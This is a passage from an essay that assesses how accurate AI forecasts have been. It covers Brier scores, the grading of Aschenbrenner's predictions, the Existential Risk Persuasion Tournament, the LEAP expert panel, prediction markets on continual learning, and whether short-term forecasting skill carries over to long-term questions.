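| Hit rate | 50% | 50% |
| How often such events usually happen | 20% | 60% |
| Hits expected from that frequency | 2 | 6 |
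| Forecaster's own probability | 50% | 90% |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Brier score from stating the usual frequency | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Ines found events that were much more likely than they looked, and her probabilities matched the results. Tom would have done better by giving the usual frequency as his probability every time. If they publish their predictions without probabilities, their records look identical. If one more of Tom's easy predictions had come true, his record would look better than Ines's, although he would still be overconfident.

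The State of AI Report also publishes its predictions without probabilities, so its Brier score can't be calculated. Excluding predictions graded partly correct, 33 of 56 came true, or 59%. Giving each a 60% probability would have been well calibrated and scored 0.24, while giving each 90% would have been badly overconfident and scored 0.34. Adding a probability to each prediction would take a few minutes a year and let readers calculate the actual score.

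### Three scorecards for one essay

Graders also have to decide what counts as a single prediction. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027 and a race between the United States and China. About two years later, graders agreed on much of what it had predicted about the technology but produced very different totals.

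Dubach, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, counted eight predictions about technology and infrastructure as confirmed and eight about political economy as false, a success rate of 50%. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Claude grade Aschenbrenner's essay by theme and Gemini criticize the results. A reader of that evaluation judged three predictions on track, one wrong and two open, or 75% on track if the open ones are excluded.

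Harris and the reader agreed that investment had kept up with the essay's forecasts, and that Aschenbrenner was wrong to expect open models to decline. Opinions differed more about China. Harris judged that competition had intensified as predicted. One commenter saw no arms race, and another thought Chinese companies had become more competitive but saw little sign of a large national effort.

Even a numerical prediction was hard to grade. Aschenbrenner had predicted annualized AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest figure Harris had in March was $60 billion. Harris called this the clearest miss, then softened the wording after a commenter objected that the prediction was off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so the prediction was almost exactly right if combined revenue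 is the right measure.

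## Whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones

Forecasts of AI that learns on the job run to 2028, 2032 and beyond. Until they resolve, we can judge the forecasters mainly by how well they answered shorter-term questions. That helps only if skill at predicting the next year extends to predicting the next decade. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link between short-term and long-term accuracy in a tournament it held in 2022.

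### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counted 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts among the tournament's 169 participants. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a government-funded geopolitical forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Earlier research found that these forecasters stayed accurate over several years, so luck is unlikely to explain their results.

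*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) covers 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease, ranging from the next few years to human extinction by 2100. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but the paper reports that participants disagreed widely and that months of debate barely brought them closer.

In mid-2025, the institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by then for a report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The report's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

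| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Their logarithmic scores, −3.77 and −2.45, differ more clearly because the experts gave the outcome almost four times as much probability.

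Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

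Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone can predict a breakthrough, since a person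 who never expects one will usually do well.

### Short-term accuracy and views about 2100

The institute also divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

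The quarter of forecasters who were most accurate on short-term questions did not share a view of the risk from AI by 2100 that others could adopt. If nearly all of them had given a high risk, that would have been some reason to believe them. Their disagreement doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, because nobody yet knows which estimates for 2100 were good.

The test was also not very sensitive. With 169 people, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as

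0.30 × √0.25 = 0.15

and the institute might well have missed it. The result is better evidence against a strong link than against a modest one.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would be another large miss for both groups, while a no would provide little evidence of which group was more accurate.

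### The expert panel's first results

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about once a month for three years. The panel's first forecasts that could be checked were again too low.

On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, perhaps because the set of problems changes.

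Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Most panelists thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. This was a fairly ordinary miss, since the outcome fell within the range predicted by Todd, who was on the panel.

The panel's June 2026 report also compared two estimates its members had made, nine months apart, of AI's importance in 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. For 74% of panelists, the second answer was within one point of the first.

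In the same report, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here meant affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought was 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' median date is around 2057. With it, they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% under that assumption (50 / 80), which is halfway between those two figures.

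The AGI question also asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, not when it would exist. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the other panelists will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had already found an error in how the institute presented an earlier question of this kind, and the institute revised the report.

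The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon are easier to check. Experts expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours by 2030. That is roughly one doubling every three years, but the time horizon had been doubling every seven months or faster. One model had already reached about three hours before the survey closed. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months from there, it would reach eight hours in less than ten months. The experts' forecast for 2030 therefore implied a sharp slowdown, and there was no sign of one in the recent data.

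### Public questions about memory

A few prediction markets directly concern continual learning. The most precise is Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* LMArena is a website that ranks models by users' votes. The question resolves to yes if, before 1 January 2028, a model in the top ten has a public version that changes its own weights during use or between sessions to take in new information. Test-time training and small sets of extra weights such as LoRA would count, but saved notes and stored conversations would not.

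Traders gave this a 57% chance in May 2026. A related question, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, stood at 25% in March. But its detailed rules still had the 2028 deadline, so it is unclear which date its three traders meant. If they meant the end of 2026, the two prices are roughly consistent, because a constant monthly chance that gives 57% by the end of 2027 gives about 28% by the end of 2026. If they followed the written rules, the two markets priced the same event at 25% and 57%.

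These rules specify where the information has to be stored, which most forecasts of continual learning don't, but they don't require the model to get better at anything. A chatbot that stored a user's birthday in a few extra weights might count, so the market could resolve to yes years before an AI passes Patel's test of six months as a video editor. An excellent system from a start-up wouldn't count unless it ranked among the ten most popular models.

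Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* is much looser. It requires a major conceptual advance that makes language models in general better at learning from context, and a paper with impressive results is not enough. The odds rose from 37% in mid-September 2025 to 40% in late October. The market had about a dozen traders and no agreed meaning of "major", so the three-point rise may reflect one person's opinion. The sleep framework and similar methods were still mostly research papers in December 2026, so they would probably not qualify. If the question resolves to no, a forecast of 40% gets a Brier score of 0.16.

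### Reasons to doubt that skill carries over

The wording of long-term questions is one obstacle. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, that someone may be well calibrated on whether a model will score above 90% on MMLU by a given date, but poorly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level intelligence. Anyone can check an MMLU score, but the answer to the second question depends partly on what the forecaster thinks intelligence is, and practice with benchmark questions doesn't help much with that.

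Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". This is a good reason not to trust a date just because an AI researcher gave it. It is weaker evidence about whether short-term accuracy carries over to long-term questions. Most of the predictions were informal and nobody had systematically tracked them, so Armstrong and Sotala could not check whether people with good short-term records had given better dates.

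Long-term questions also give forecasters little chance to learn. Lu (2025) compared language models with people in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, using questions that resolved after 38 days on average. Someone who answers questions like these can discover and correct a bad habit within weeks, which isn't possible when forecasting 2040. Sempere (2023) likewise argued in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

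Forecasting skill may not even carry over from one subject to another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September, and Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November. If either counts, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90. AI researchers had done no better. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, which Todd cites, the median respondent expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054.

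The superforecasters built their record mostly in geopolitics, so their misses on AI suggest that the change of subject matters even when the deadline is only months away. Some experts whom Alexander consulted doubted that there was an anomaly, and good forecasters should sometimes be surprised. But events given a 5% chance should happen only about one time in twenty, and these surprises have nearly all been in the same direction.

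A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found something similar on a much larger scale. It covered about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, with deadlines from hours to years away, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were consistently biased in some of the most consequential areas. So crowds can be well calibrated on questions that take years to resolve, though an average over all subjects may hide poor calibration in the subject of interest.

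*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that AI forecasters earned their reputations by extending technical trends, but that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was much more accurate about technology than about propaganda and politics, and *AI 2027* was wrong about China centralizing its AI companies. For continual learning, this is mainly a problem for forecasts about products. A forecaster's record on technical trends helps in judging their forecast of when a laboratory will find a method that works, but helps much less in judging their forecast of whether a government or a worried company will keep that method off the market.

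### Why AI questions tend to miss together

Even where skill carries over, measuring it takes many questions. In a calculation that Lu cites, a perfect forecaster competes in a 50-question tournament against a forecaster whose expected score is 6.5% worse, and the worse forecaster wins 24% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 270 questions, assuming that errors on different questions are independent.

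Questions about AI don't meet that assumption, because many of them depend on the general pace of progress. Todd attributes much of his early error to misjudging that pace. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between that trend and the old one. The faster trend continued, so several of his forecasts were too low at once.

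Suppose the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ. Then n questions measure a forecaster's average error only as precisely as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlations below are only examples.

| Correlation between errors | Value of 30 questions | Value of 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

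If the correlation between questions is 0.2, thirty questions provide only as much information as four or five independent ones, and another 270 add almost nothing. Asking about more benchmarks in the same year is therefore a poor way to test a forecaster, and asking about other years or subjects would help more.

The four AI questions from the 2022 tournament favor the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters', but how strongly depends on whether the questions were independent. Multiplying each group's probabilities together gives about 0.0020 for the experts and 0.000031 for the superforecasters. If the questions were independent, the results would favor the experts' view by 65 to 1. If all four were really one test of how fast AI would improve, the right ratio would be closer to that of a typical single question, about 3 to 1. It is probably somewhere in between.

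Forecasters' errors can also be correlated. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracked a group of public forecasters and found that only Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. They may all have been responding sensibly to the same new models. But people who read the same results and each other's posts do not make independent estimates, so their agreement on a date is weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent forecasters.

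### What a short-term record is still good for

A short-term record is still useful because it is the only direct evidence of forecasting skill. A forecaster's job, confidence and skill at arguing are no better established as predictors of accuracy. The tournament's public sample also did much worse than its experts and superforecasters, so some people are clearly better than others at short-term questions. A bad record is useful too, because someone whose one-year forecasts have repeatedly underestimated AI needs a good reason to expect the same method to work over ten years.

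A good record doesn't guarantee that a forecaster's next predictions will be accurate. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but by March 2026 she considered her new forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

Long-term forecasts also usually imply short-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute used this link in a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers were likely to change their minds the most.

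Short-term questions are most useful for testing long-term forecasts when the two sides give different probabilities. Suppose people who expect continual learning soon give a 70% chance that, by the end of 2027, an assistant will measurably improve at one job over four weeks, while people who expect it late give 20%. A yes would favor the early view by 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5 to 1. A no would favor the late view by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. If both sides gave 60%, neither answer would favor either view.

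Benchmark questions are often little help in judging between short and long timelines. In the 2025 survey, people with short and long timelines did about equally well on them. Waiting to see whether continual learning arrives is not much better, since its absence at the end of 2026 would hardly favor Patel's date of 2032 over Kokotajlo's of 2028. One well-chosen question about learning on the job could therefore be more useful for judging between these dates than a year of benchmark forecasts.
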